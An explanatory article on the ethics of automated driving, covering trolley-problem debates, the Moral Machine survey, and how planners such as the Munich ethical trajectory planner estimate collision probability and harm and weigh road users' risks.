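# Ethical decision-making in automated driving under uncertainty

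## Why the ethics of automated driving is about risk

In an automated vehicle, software does all the driving, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. The ethics of automated driving concerns how that software should treat the road users it can hurt, including the vehicle's own passengers, the occupants of other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Press coverage increased sharply around 2015, and most of it dealt with imagined crashes in which the vehicle must kill one person or another. Much of the later research instead concerns risk, which combines how likely a collision is with how badly it would hurt a given person. Software cannot know exactly what the people nearby will do, so every path carries some chance of a collision, and different paths place that chance on different people.

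### From sensors to a path

An automated vehicle's software combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects, with an estimate of what each one is, where it is and how fast it is moving. It then predicts where each object will go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths, each with a probability.

The next part of the software, the planner, generates possible trajectories and picks one. A trajectory is a path with a planned speed at each point. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, draw the candidates as lines through the whole area of road that the vehicle could physically reach. A formula called the cost function scores each candidate by adding up such things as collision risk, discomfort and lost time, and the planner picks the candidate with the lowest score.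 The vehicle follows that trajectory only until new sensor readings arrive and the cycle repeats, many times a second. Some developers instead train a single neural network to do most of this work. Nobody then writes the trade-offs as a formula, but the resulting trajectories still expose some people to more risk than others.

An automated vehicle has to act on uncertain estimates. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, gives an example in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016). The software estimates a 90 percent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70 percent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 percent chance that the vehicle's blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63 percent chance that someone is about to enter the road, and the third leaves a 2 percent chance that another vehicle is in the blind spot.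 To decide whether to change lanes, the planner also needs numbers for how bad each collision would be, and somebody has to choose those numbers.

### Ordinary driving already divides risk

Goodall discusses a 2014 patent that covers a vehicle in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The vehicle shifts within its lane, away from the truck and towards the car, presumably because hitting the car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and none of these drivers agreed to the change in their risk.

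Following distance has similar effects. A designer might reasonably leave a longer gap behind vehicles that do unusual damage to whatever they collide with. A larger share of the remaining crashes would then involve smaller, cheaper cars, whose owners may well be poorer, though the designer only wanted to improve safety. Similarly, passing a parked van slowly protects a child who might step out from behind it, but it also delays the passengers, and a driver following too closely may run into the back of them.

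*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared two planners in simulation, one that counted only the risk to its own vehicle and one that counted everyone's. The second planner lowered the risk cost of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent each and raised its own vehicle's by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. These are calculated risks in simulated traffic, not injuries, but they suggest that the choice of whose risk to count noticeably changes how much risk each road user bears.

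Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in Germany to place an automated vehicle between two other road users, choosing from 99 positions. The chance of hitting either one was very small but grew as the gap narrowed, and the overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle. Any collision would kill everyone involved. When each neighbouring car held one person, respondents stayed close to the middle. When one car held more people, they tended to move away from it, and they moved further when the numbers were more unequal. They did much the same when they imagined themselves riding in the vehicle. They accepted a somewhat higher chance of a crash in return for a less deadly one, so avoiding collisions was not the only thing that mattered to them. The sample became less representative during the study because only 1,807 of 4,104 people passed the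 two comprehension questions and stayed in.

### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

The public debate began with a much starker case, the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named and elaborated. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may pull the switch, but that it would be wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person and save five. For Thomson, the problem is to explain why the two judgements differ.

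Writers on automated driving adapted the trolley problem by replacing the trolley with a car. Himmelreich (2018) opens with a version in which a person suddenly appears in front of an automated vehicle at the mouth of a tunnel. The vehicle can either run the person over or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. This is a dilemma in the strict sense because the vehicle will harm someone whatever it does, and its action determines who is harmed.

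Changing one detail of such cases at a time can show which detail people are responding to, even when they cannot explain their own answers. The cases can also expose a bad rule. Goodall imagines a vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A vehicle programmed to maximise safety would always hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and many people would find that unfair.

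*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of this kind. Its website, which opened in June 2016, showed visitors an automated vehicle in an unavoidable accident. Staying on course would kill one group of one to five characters, swerving would kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 cases, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possible combinations. The cases varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, number and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

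For each factor, "The Moral Machine experiment" estimated how much more likely people were to spare one kind of character than its opposite, averaged over the other factors. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak. Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" cluster made up largely of Latin American countries.

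Visitors to the site chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what societies want. They defend the data by noting that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to the American ones. A more important limitation for driving is that every character's age and fate was certain, which the researchers call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. The survey is therefore good evidence of what a great many people say about certain deaths, but not of what they would accept when the probability of death is 1 percent.

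### Objections to the trolley model

Critics object that this picture leaves out most of what makes driving decisions hard. A vehicle's planner chooses from a continuous range of trajectories rather than between a trolley's two tracks. In Goodall's version of the tunnel case, a real vehicle might swerve as far as it can without touching the wall, which could save the child if the child moves far enough. That option, which a two-way choice excludes, spreads the danger between the child and the passenger.

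Trolley cases also fix the outcomes in advance. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) works through a case in which a heavy truck veers towards an automated vehicle carrying five passengers, and the vehicle can escape only by swerving onto a pavement where an elderly man is walking. The truck's weight, its speed at impact and whether its driver will steer back in time are all unknown, and the software has only an estimate of how slippery the road is. The pedestrian may step aside, or may be sturdier than he looks. Many people would think it wrong to hit him if that were certain to kill him, but trolley cases never require a judgement about whether it would still be wrong if the chance of killing him were 10 percent, or 1 percent.

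The trolley problem also leaves out how the people came to be on the tracks. After a real crash, people want to know who was at fault, and Nyholm and Smids argue that decisions about the software have to take moral and legal responsibility into account. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, a review of the dispute, Nyholm (2023) adds that, according to the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, a person whose recklessness created the danger may fairly have to bear more of it. The bystander at the switch also has only seconds to decide, whereas engineers, regulators and others settle the vehicle's behaviour months or years ahead, for a whole class of situations, and can consider anything they think relevant.

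Some critics go further and deny that such dilemmas will occur. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Rebecca Davnall argues from the physics of tyres and braking that an emergency stop in a straight line is always the best response. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that this fails when the obstacles are at different distances, because the path with the shortest stopping distance may then not be the best one. Himmelreich doubts that a vehicle could be going too fast to avoid a crash and yet have enough control to determine whom it hits. These objections do not apply to the motorway example, in which nothing has gone wrong and the vehicle is under full control.

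### What the trolley problem can still settle

The philosopher Geoff Keeling gives the fullest defence of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). He compares them to the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles have no size and collide without losing energy. No real gas meets these assumptions, but the law describes real gases well enough to be useful. Similarly, an unrealistic case can be useful because it isolates one moral consideration. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. An automated vehicle could brake and let the crash happen, or save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing them. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the vehicle would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, and concludes that it matters whether a vehicle does harm or merely allows it.

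The answer to the complaint about certainty depends on the idea of expected utility, the standard way of evaluating a choice whose result is unknown. List the possible states of the world, give each a probability *p*, and give the outcome of the action in each state a value *u*. The expected utility of the action is then

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

and the rule is to take the action with the highest total. Planners usually work with costs instead of values and take the lowest, which comes to the same thing. Goodall reproduces a worked example from a Google patent, in which a vehicle stuck behind a truck at a junction considers moving left for a better view of the traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a cost of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, so it adds 1 to the total. The four possible collisions add 6.5 between them. Spoiling a planned right turn, at a cost of 50 and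 a probability of 100 percent, adds 50. The patent's figures are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on the values someone types in.

Keeling replies that trolley cases are about the values of outcomes (*u*), not their probabilities (*p*). Adding probabilities creates the further problem of combining values across possible worlds, but it does not settle what has value.

Nyholm and Smids's truck case supports this. Suppose that swerving is sure to save the five passengers, that staying in lane is sure to kill them, and that each passenger's death has a cost of 1 and the pedestrian's a cost of *K*. Someone who makes the trolley judgement that the swerve is wrong when it is certain to kill the pedestrian must set *K* above 5. If they also think the swerve is right when the chance of killing him is 1 percent, *K*/100 must be below 5, so any *K* between 5 and 500 is consistent with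 both views. An infinite *K*, which amounts to an absolute ban on killing, would rule out the swerve at any probability above zero, and would also rule out most driving.

This calculation treats a 1 percent chance of killing someone as exactly one hundredth as bad as killing them. Goodall would instead have the value of a life rise much more steeply as death becomes more likely. Trolley cases can't settle which approach is right because the probabilities in them never vary. Keeling's defence therefore succeeds for the values but leaves open how to treat probability.

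### The dilemma spread over a fleet

Small risks can add up to almost certain deaths when many vehicles run the same software. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, call this a statistical trolley problem. Krügel and Uhl explain that if a traffic situation occurs a million times, some accidents become unavoidable in the aggregate. In the motorway example, suppose, using invented numbers, that shifting towards the small car moves a one-in-ten-million chance of a death from the truck's side to the car's. The risk moved by a single manoeuvre is negligible, but if a fleet performs it a billion times, about a hundred deaths fall on drivers of small cars instead of truck drivers. The designers can know beforehand which group the victims will come from, though not who they will be.

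Human drivers also drift towards one side of the lane, but each does so differently and mostly without thinking about it. An automated vehicle's code applies one policy everywhere, and somebody could have written a different policy. This is the strongest reason for treating lane position and following distance as ethical choices, and it holds whether or not a vehicle ever meets a true dilemma.

### Theories of what to count

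Expected utility is a method for handling probabilities, but it doesn't specify what the values should be. Moral theories set those values in different ways.

Utilitarian ethics judges acts by the total good and harm they produce, counting everyone equally. A planner that adds up the risks to all road users and picks the action with the lowest total is close to utilitarian. But a planner can maximise expected utility without being utilitarian, for example if it treats killing as worse than letting die.

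In duty-based (deontological) ethics, some acts are wrong even when they would lead to less harm. In Immanuel Kant's version, people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In software, duties tend to appear as constraints that a trajectory must meet, however well it scores on other criteria.

In contract-based ethics, a rule is justified if the people affected would agree to it or, in T. M. Scanlon's version, if none of them could reasonably reject it. John Rawls asked what people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. On the road, they would not know whether they would be the passenger or the cyclist. Derek Leben used this idea to design a crash algorithm that makes the lowest chance of survival among the people involved as high as possible.

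### Known and unknown probabilities

The planner needs probabilities whichever theory supplies the values, and some probabilities are much better founded than others. Engineers can measure a vehicle's stopping distance on dry asphalt through repeated tests. But a model has to estimate the chance that a particular pedestrian will step off the kerb, and its data may include no one who behaved quite like that pedestrian. Decision theorists call decisions "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are not, although writers on automated driving often use the terms loosely. Much of driving is closer to decision-making under uncertainty. Nyholm and Smids note that general pedestrian fatality rates may predict little about one elderly man, and that estimates of what he will do may have to come from simulation experiments instead of statistics.

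A planner that treats both kinds of number alike can choose the more harmful action. In the truck case with *K* at 100, a planner that puts the chance of killing the pedestrian at 1 percent gives the swerve an expected harm of 1, against 5 for staying in lane, so it swerves. If the true chance is 10 percent, the swerve's expected harm is 10, and the planner should have stayed in lane.

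## Estimating the probability and the harm of a collision

A planner can calculate a person's risk on a given trajectory by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do them. A group at the Technical University of Munich has documented one such method in unusual detail. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) sets out the method, and Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains each step.

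For example, an automated car with one passenger might be behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The planner has to assess three options: waiting, passing the cyclist closely, or passing wide, which brings the automated car nearer to the oncoming car.

### Predicting where people will be

The Munich planner predicts movements with a neural network called Wale-Net. Its inputs are up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the past positions of others nearby, and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second into the future, the network produces an expected position and a normal (bell-shaped) probability distribution around it. Five numbers define the distribution: two coordinates for its center, a standard deviation in each direction for its width, and a correlation for its tilt.

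During training, the developers scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood. This score is bad when the network gave a low probability to the place where the road user actually went, so it penalises overconfidence. It also penalises vagueness, because a very wide probability distribution is low everywhere.

A probability distribution with a single peak describes people's movements crudely. A cyclist at a junction may go straight on or turn left, but she won't do something halfway between. Geisslinger also points out that nothing confines the distribution to places where a vehicle can drive. Some of the probability falls beyond walls and barriers, leaving too little on the road, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision there. The distribution also covers only uncertainty about what people will do next, not errors in detecting them or in locating the vehicle itself.

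### From prediction to collision probability

The method treats the vehicle's own planned position as certain. At each moment the vehicle will occupy a rectangle of road, and the collision probability is the share of the hill that stands on that rectangle:

*p* ≈ ∬ *f*(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*

Here *f* is the height of the hill, and the integral runs over the rectangle. Since the other road user has a length too, Geisslinger adds two more hills, one for the front and one for the rear. The method counts a collision only if the two shapes overlap at that moment. It does not count positions that the other road user could have reached only by driving through the automated vehicle, because checking for them would take too long.

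Computing time is a serious constraint because the planner makes a new two-second plan ten times a second, and each time it needs a collision probability for every trajectory, road user and time step. Some planners save time by drawing one circle around each vehicle, which treats cars as much wider than they are. Others simulate many random futures and count the collisions, which is accurate but slow.

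In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) instead cover each vehicle with several overlapping circles. The circles enclose the whole vehicle and stick out slightly, so the calculated probability can be too high but never too low if the predicted distribution is right. With three circles per vehicle, an estimate took 0.43 milliseconds on a laptop.

Li and Okhrin (2025) take a different shortcut in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. They first check whether the vehicle would touch the other road user's expected position, and set the collision probability to zero if it would not. This saves a lot of computing but discards most of the information in the prediction. Neither way of passing the cyclist touches anyone's expected position, so both would count as free of risk, and passing at 30 centimetres would score the same as passing at two metres.

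### Combining the moments of a manoeuvre

These calculations give a separate probability for each tenth of a second, whereas the planner needs one figure for the whole trajectory. Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest risk at any moment:

*R* = max over *t* of *p*(*t*) × *H*(*t*)

where *H* is the harm. Their reason is that successive moments are not independent. If the cyclist is further left than predicted, she will probably still be further left a tenth of a second later, so counting both moments in full would count the same error twice.

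The maximum ignores how long the danger lasts. A trajectory with a collision probability of 0.0005 at a single moment scores the same as one that stays at 0.0005 for two seconds beside the cyclist. The probability of a collision at some point can't be lower than the probability at the worst moment, so if the momentary estimates are right, any error in the maximum is an underestimate.

The obvious alternative is to treat the moments as independent. The probability of at least one collision is then

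1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

In *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023) explain why this fails. As the time steps get finer, the calculated probability approaches 1 for every path. Suppose the probability is 0.0005 at each step for two seconds. The formula gives about 1 percent with steps of a tenth of a second, 10 percent with steps of a hundredth and 63 percent with steps of a thousandth, although nothing on the road has changed. Adding the probabilities has the same fault. Very coarse steps can make the estimate too low, because a collision can happen between two of them.

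According to Paiola and colleagues, the right formula for collision probability depends on the kind of hazard. A pillar whose exact position is unknown is either in the robot's way or not, so checking more often does not increase the danger. Falling rocks, however, pose a new danger at every moment. A cyclist seems to be in between, since she may be following a path that the network predicted wrongly, or may swerve at any time.

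Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, measured how much the choice matters. They took 446 overtakes from a Formula One video game and simulated 2,000 possible paths of the other car in each to find the correct collision probability. Estimates that assumed independence were off by 0.45 on average. Estimates that used the maximum were off by 0.48, but these also represented each car as a circle, so their error can't be attributed to the maximum alone.

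Weiss and Behl's own method was off by only 0.065. It turns the probability at each moment into a rate of collisions, *p*/(1 − *p*), and adds up that rate over the six seconds of the manoeuvre:

1 − exp(−∫ *p*/(1 − *p*) d*t*)

This method worked well for racing, but its result depends on measuring time in seconds, and there is no physical reason to choose seconds over minutes. It might do worse in ordinary traffic, where cars are much farther apart than in racing and collision probabilities are tiny.

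### Estimating harm

The harm model starts from the physics of the crash. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, the change in velocity is

Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed just before the impact and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two are closing on each other. In a head-on crash it is the sum of their speeds, and when one runs into the back of the other it is the difference. The fraction in front divides this speed between them, and the lighter one gets the larger share.

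Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The closing speed is 30 km/h. The collision changes the cyclist's velocity by about 28 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h.

A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1, then converts the change in velocity into harm:

*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*ₐ))

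The coefficient *c*₁ sets how steeply harm rises with the change in velocity, and *c*ₐ adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the Crash Report Sampling System, a database of crashes kept by the US road safety agency, NHTSA. They fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. At the same change in velocity, the estimated harm is higher for unprotected road users.

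The curve gives the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (the most severe), and MAIS3+ means that the person's worst injury is at least grade 3, or "serious". A harm of 0.4 is therefore a 40 percent chance of a serious or worse injury, not an injury 40 percent as bad as death.

The curve never reaches zero, so it predicts a little harm even when velocity does not change. Geisslinger regards this as unimportant, since two objects at a standstill do not collide.

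### The cyclist example in numbers

The figures for the cyclist example are invented and far above real ones, to keep the arithmetic readable. A collision with the oncoming car has a harm of 0.4 each for the passenger and the oncoming driver. A collision with the cyclist has a harm of 0.6 for her if it happens during a pass, and 0.3 if it happens while the car waits behind her, because the car is then travelling at nearly her speed. Hitting the cyclist does not injure the passenger.

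| | Probability of hitting the oncoming car | Probability of hitting the cyclist | Passenger's risk per 100,000 | Oncoming driver's risk per 100,000 | Cyclist's risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass wide | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Pass close | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 4 | 4 | 42 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The cyclist's risk in the wide pass, for example, is 0.0002 × 0.6 = 0.00012, or 12 per 100,000. Because harm is a probability of serious injury, this means that if cars made this manoeuvre 100,000 times, about 12 cyclists would be seriously injured. Passing close instead of wide lowers the risk to the passenger and the oncoming driver from 20 to 4 each, but raises the cyclist's from 12 to 42. Waiting is safest for all three but takes longer, and the planner still has to weigh these differences against each other.

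### When one person faces several collisions

Each person in the example can be hurt in only one way. A passenger in heavier traffic might face several possible collisions, and Geisslinger and colleagues combine these as if they were independent:

*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂) … (1 − *R*ₙ)

They do this only for the automated vehicle, when they compare its risk with a permitted maximum, because its sensors can't detect every danger that other people face. For small risks, the formula gives almost the same result as addition. For example, risks of 20 and 12 per 100,000 combine to 31.998 instead of 32. *FPR* (2018), a paper on fast risk estimates for robots, makes the same point about collision probabilities.

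Assuming that collisions are independent rarely distorts the total much, but it ignores that they can have a common cause. If the cyclist swerves around a pothole, the automated car may hit her, brake hard and be hit by the van behind. Because the formula treats the two collisions as unrelated, it gives the pair a probability close to zero.

The planner also counts only collisions that involve the automated vehicle. If the vehicle pulls out to pass, an oncoming driver may brake and be hit from behind by another car. The planner doesn't include any resulting injury in anyone's risk. Geisslinger leaves such collisions out because, in the model, they do not depend on which trajectory the planner picks, although in real traffic they can.

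### Moral choices in the harm model

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But assigning every crash a harm value requires some comparison between the two, and their model gives them equal weight. A broken thigh bone, paralysis and death each count as one serious injury, while injuries below grade 3 are not counted. Two crashes with the same chance of serious injury therefore get the same harm value, even if one is much more likely to kill.

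The shape of the curve makes this problem worse at high speeds. Once a serious injury is almost certain, a faster impact barely raises the harm value, though it makes death more likely. A planner that relies on the curve alone therefore gives little weight to braking from a deadly speed to one that is dangerous but less likely to kill. Geisslinger defends the measure by arguing that the chance of a serious injury should rise with the overall severity of a crash. This argument is reasonable for most town driving but weaker for motorways.

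The model leaves out damage to property, because the law and the ethics guidelines that the group followed clearly put people first. It also leaves out age, sex and quality of life, to avoid discriminating between people. But the same blow is more likely to seriously injure someone of 80 than someone of 20, so a model without age underestimates the older person's risk and gives them too little room. Including age could correct this, but it would also let a manufacturer favour the young, as visitors to the Moral Machine tended to do. The model also leaves out helmets, so it would not steer towards a motorcyclist because they wear one.

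The harm value leaves out the number of people in a vehicle because the automated vehicle usually lacks this information. A car carrying five people therefore gets the same value as an identical car carrying one. Krügel and Uhl's respondents, who knew the numbers, tended to move away from the fuller car.

### Bias in the crash data

Crash records introduce unintended biases. The curves the Munich group fitted predict more harm from an impact on the driver's side than from the same impact on the passenger's side, because every car in traffic has a driver but many have no front passenger. A planner using these curves would slightly favor hitting cars on the passenger's side, and anyone sitting there would face the extra risk.

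The group corrected this by giving mirror-image impacts the same harm value. The correction makes the model worse at predicting the average number of injuries, because passenger seats are empty more often than drivers' seats. The moral argument for it is that a person shouldn't get less protection because other people seldom sit in that seat.

Other biases are harder to remove. The database covers only crashes that US police reported, so it misses many minor bumps, which probably makes slow impacts look more dangerous than they are. Vehicles and roads also differ between countries, so a curve fitted in the United States may be wrong elsewhere.

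Perhaps few people ever examine such details. The harm prediction came from a bachelor's thesis by Tobias Geissenberger, according to the contributor list in the planner's public code (TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*). Li and Okhrin later adopted the same formulas for their own planner. One student project has therefore shaped how at least two research planners compare injuries, though that doesn't make the curves wrong.

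### Other definitions of risk

Multiplying probability by harm is only one way to define risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) compares the definitions in standards and regulations. ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which need not involve injury. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, combines the probability of harm with its severity, but counts damage to property and the environment as harm. UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles use a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for unreasonable risk, but neither defines risk itself.

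Nolte and colleagues suggest widening the definition of harm to include the violation of other things people value, such as mobility or obeying the law. This would include losses that an injury scale misses, but it could also combine the delay of waiting behind the cyclist and the danger of passing her in a single number. The Munich planner keeps mobility and risk as separate terms, so anyone reading its cost function can see how much injury it allows to save time.

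Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as expected severity, which sounds like the Munich definition, but they measure severity as energy:

*s* = *w* × *m*₁*m*₂ / (2(*m*₁ + *m*₂)) × (a term for the speeds)

The speed term is *v*₁² + *v*₂² in a head-on collision and *v*₁² − *v*₂² when vehicle 1 runs into the back of vehicle 2. The researchers set the weight *w* by hand, based on which parts of the vehicles touch. It is 20 when the front of one vehicle hits the middle of the other, 5 when two fronts meet and 1 otherwise. In the researchers' simulations of side collisions, the risk peaked at 121,000 for an impact on the driver's door and at 69,000 for one near the rear.

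These values have no fixed upper limit, so they can't be compared with the Munich group's scale from 0 to 1. The formula also gives one severity for the whole collision, so it can't show that a cyclist would suffer more than the driver who hits her. The speed terms are also questionable, because the energy that a crash can release depends on the square of the closing speed. At speeds of 15 and 5 metres per second, a head-on crash would release four times as much energy as a rear-end one, but the formula, before weighting, makes it only 1.25 times as severe. Tolksdorf and colleagues present this severity model as an example that others could replace, and their method for estimating the probability does not depend on it.

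Risk may also depend on whose information goes into the estimate. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* describes an automated vehicle that overtakes through another driver's blind spot. Its sensors may show plenty of room, but the other driver doesn't know the vehicle is there. The paper criticises the Munich planner for using only the automated vehicle's view and for ignoring that a collision can hurt one party more than the other. The criticism about injuries is mistaken, because the formula for the change in velocity gives each party a separate value.

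The criticism about information is stronger. A cyclist who hasn't noticed the car behind her is more likely to move into its path than one who has. But the vehicle would have to estimate what she has noticed, and models for this barely exist. In their simulations, the researchers simply assigned other road users a low, moderate or high level of uncertainty about what the automated vehicle would do.

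## Choosing a trajectory by weighing everyone's risk

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner uses fixed rules to make choices like the one in the cyclist example. It estimates every person's risk on each candidate trajectory, then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. It then calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest non-empty level and picks the one with the lowest cost.

### Generating and sorting the candidates

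The planner starts from a reference path along the middle of the lanes that lead to the destination. It describes any position on the road by the distance along this path and the distance to one side of it. For each candidate trajectory, it picks a sideways position and a speed for the vehicle to reach two seconds from now, then joins the vehicle's present state to that end state with polynomial curves that keep changes in acceleration gentle. Five sideways positions and ten speeds, for example, give 50 candidates. Geisslinger also tried looking further ahead, but this took more computing time without noticeably improving the plans.

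The lowest level holds trajectories that the vehicle can't physically drive, such as those that need a tighter turn than its steering allows. The second level holds those that would end in a collision if other road users moved as predicted. The third holds those that avoid a predicted collision but expose someone to more risk than is permitted. The highest level holds the valid trajectories, which pass every check. The planner drops to a lower level only when all the levels above it are empty, so it always has a trajectory to choose, even in an emergency where every option is bad.

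### The maximum acceptable risk

Geisslinger and colleagues call the permitted risk the maximum acceptable risk. They let a trajectory exceed this limit only if no trajectory within it exists. They allow this exception because a vehicle that had to avoid all risk would never move off, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

In the cyclist example, a limit of 30 per 100,000 rules out the close pass, which gives the cyclist a risk of 42. The wide pass has a slightly higher total risk (52 against 50) but remains valid, because the limit applies to each person separately and nobody's risk exceeds 20. With a limit of 15, only waiting would be valid. With a limit of 2, even waiting would be too risky, so all three options would fall into the same lower level. The planner would then compare them on risk alone, ignoring delay and discomfort, and choose to wait.

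Such a limit is attractive because people can set one number instead of writing a rule for every manoeuvre. Geisslinger demonstrated this with a simulated vehicle stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the vehicle pulled out to overtake. Its cost function penalises driving below the target speed, so the more the scooter slowed it down, the more risk it accepted. With a limit of one in ten million, the same planner stayed behind the scooter, although nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking or safe distances. The two-second horizon mattered because a planner that looks only one second ahead can't assess overtaking properly and may pull out before it can predict the danger.

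A limit for one manoeuvre doesn't determine how safe a whole journey is. If a vehicle was always exactly at a risk limit of one in ten million, and every two seconds brought a new, independent danger, it would seriously injure someone about once in 5,600 hours. At a limit of one in 100,000, it would do so about once in 56 hours. Most driving is far below any such limit, so the real rate would be lower, but the limit alone doesn't guarantee that. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of limit to public debate and offer the safety of human drivers as a first indication.

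### The cost function

For valid trajectories, the cost covers risk, mobility and comfort. If there are none, the planner uses the cost for risk alone. That cost combines four principles:

*b* × *B* + *e* × *E* + *m* × *M* − (*b*/*n*) × *D*

*B* is the average risk, *E* measures inequality between people's risks, *M* depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, and *D* is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger. The letters *b*, *e* and *m* are weights, and *n* is the number of people. The preprint of the planner's paper prints the average-risk term again in place of the discount, so the two would cancel out. The text shows that this is a misprint, and Geisslinger's thesis gives the formula above.

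For the cyclist example, with risks again per 100,000, the principles other than responsibility give these results:

| | Average risk (*B*) | Inequality (*E*) | *B* + *E* | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass wide | 17.3 | 5.3 | 22.7 | 0.6 |
| Pass close | 16.7 | 25.3 | 42.0 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

### Lowest average risk

*B* = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*

Geisslinger and colleagues call this utilitarian part of the planner the Bayes principle, after a rule in decision theory for maximising expected utility. On this principle alone, the close pass scores slightly better than the wide one, although the cyclist then bears 84 percent of the total risk (42 of 50).

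Geisslinger gives a starker case with two options. In the first, one person has a 50 percent chance of a harm of 1 and a second person is safe. In the second, both have a 50 percent chance of a harm of 0.6. Under the Bayes principle, the first option is better because its total risk is 0.5 instead of 0.6, but many people would prefer the second because the danger is shared.

Dividing by *n* doesn't change which trajectory has the lowest risk, because *n* is the same for all of them. It is meant to keep the risk term in the same range on empty and crowded streets, but it also gives risk less weight relative to time when more people are nearby. In the cyclist example, passing wide instead of waiting raises the average risk by 16.3. If the sensors also detect 17 people on the pavement whom none of the options endangers, the average rises by only 2.45, so a much smaller time saving justifies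 the pass, although the cyclist is in as much danger as before. The maximum acceptable risk offers some protection against this because it doesn't depend on how many people are present.

### Equality

*E* = (sum of |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over all pairs of people) / (number of pairs)

The equality principle is meant to stop the planner from lowering total risk by concentrating it on one person. On the close pass, the passenger and the oncoming driver have the same risk, but each differs from the cyclist by 38, so the average difference over the three pairs is 25.3. On the wide pass it is only 5.3. Adding this difference to the average risk with equal weight reverses the ranking, with the wide pass scoring 22.7 and the close pass 42, where lower is better. The two passes differ so little in average risk that an equality weight one thirtieth as large as the Bayes weight would tie them, and any larger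 weight would favour the wide pass.

Equality has a weakness, which Geisslinger and colleagues had already pointed out in their 2021 paper. A planner that used only equality would choose certain death for two people over a 1 percent chance of a harm of 0.01 for one of them and no risk for the other. Combining the principles avoids this result, because the two certain deaths make the average risk far higher.

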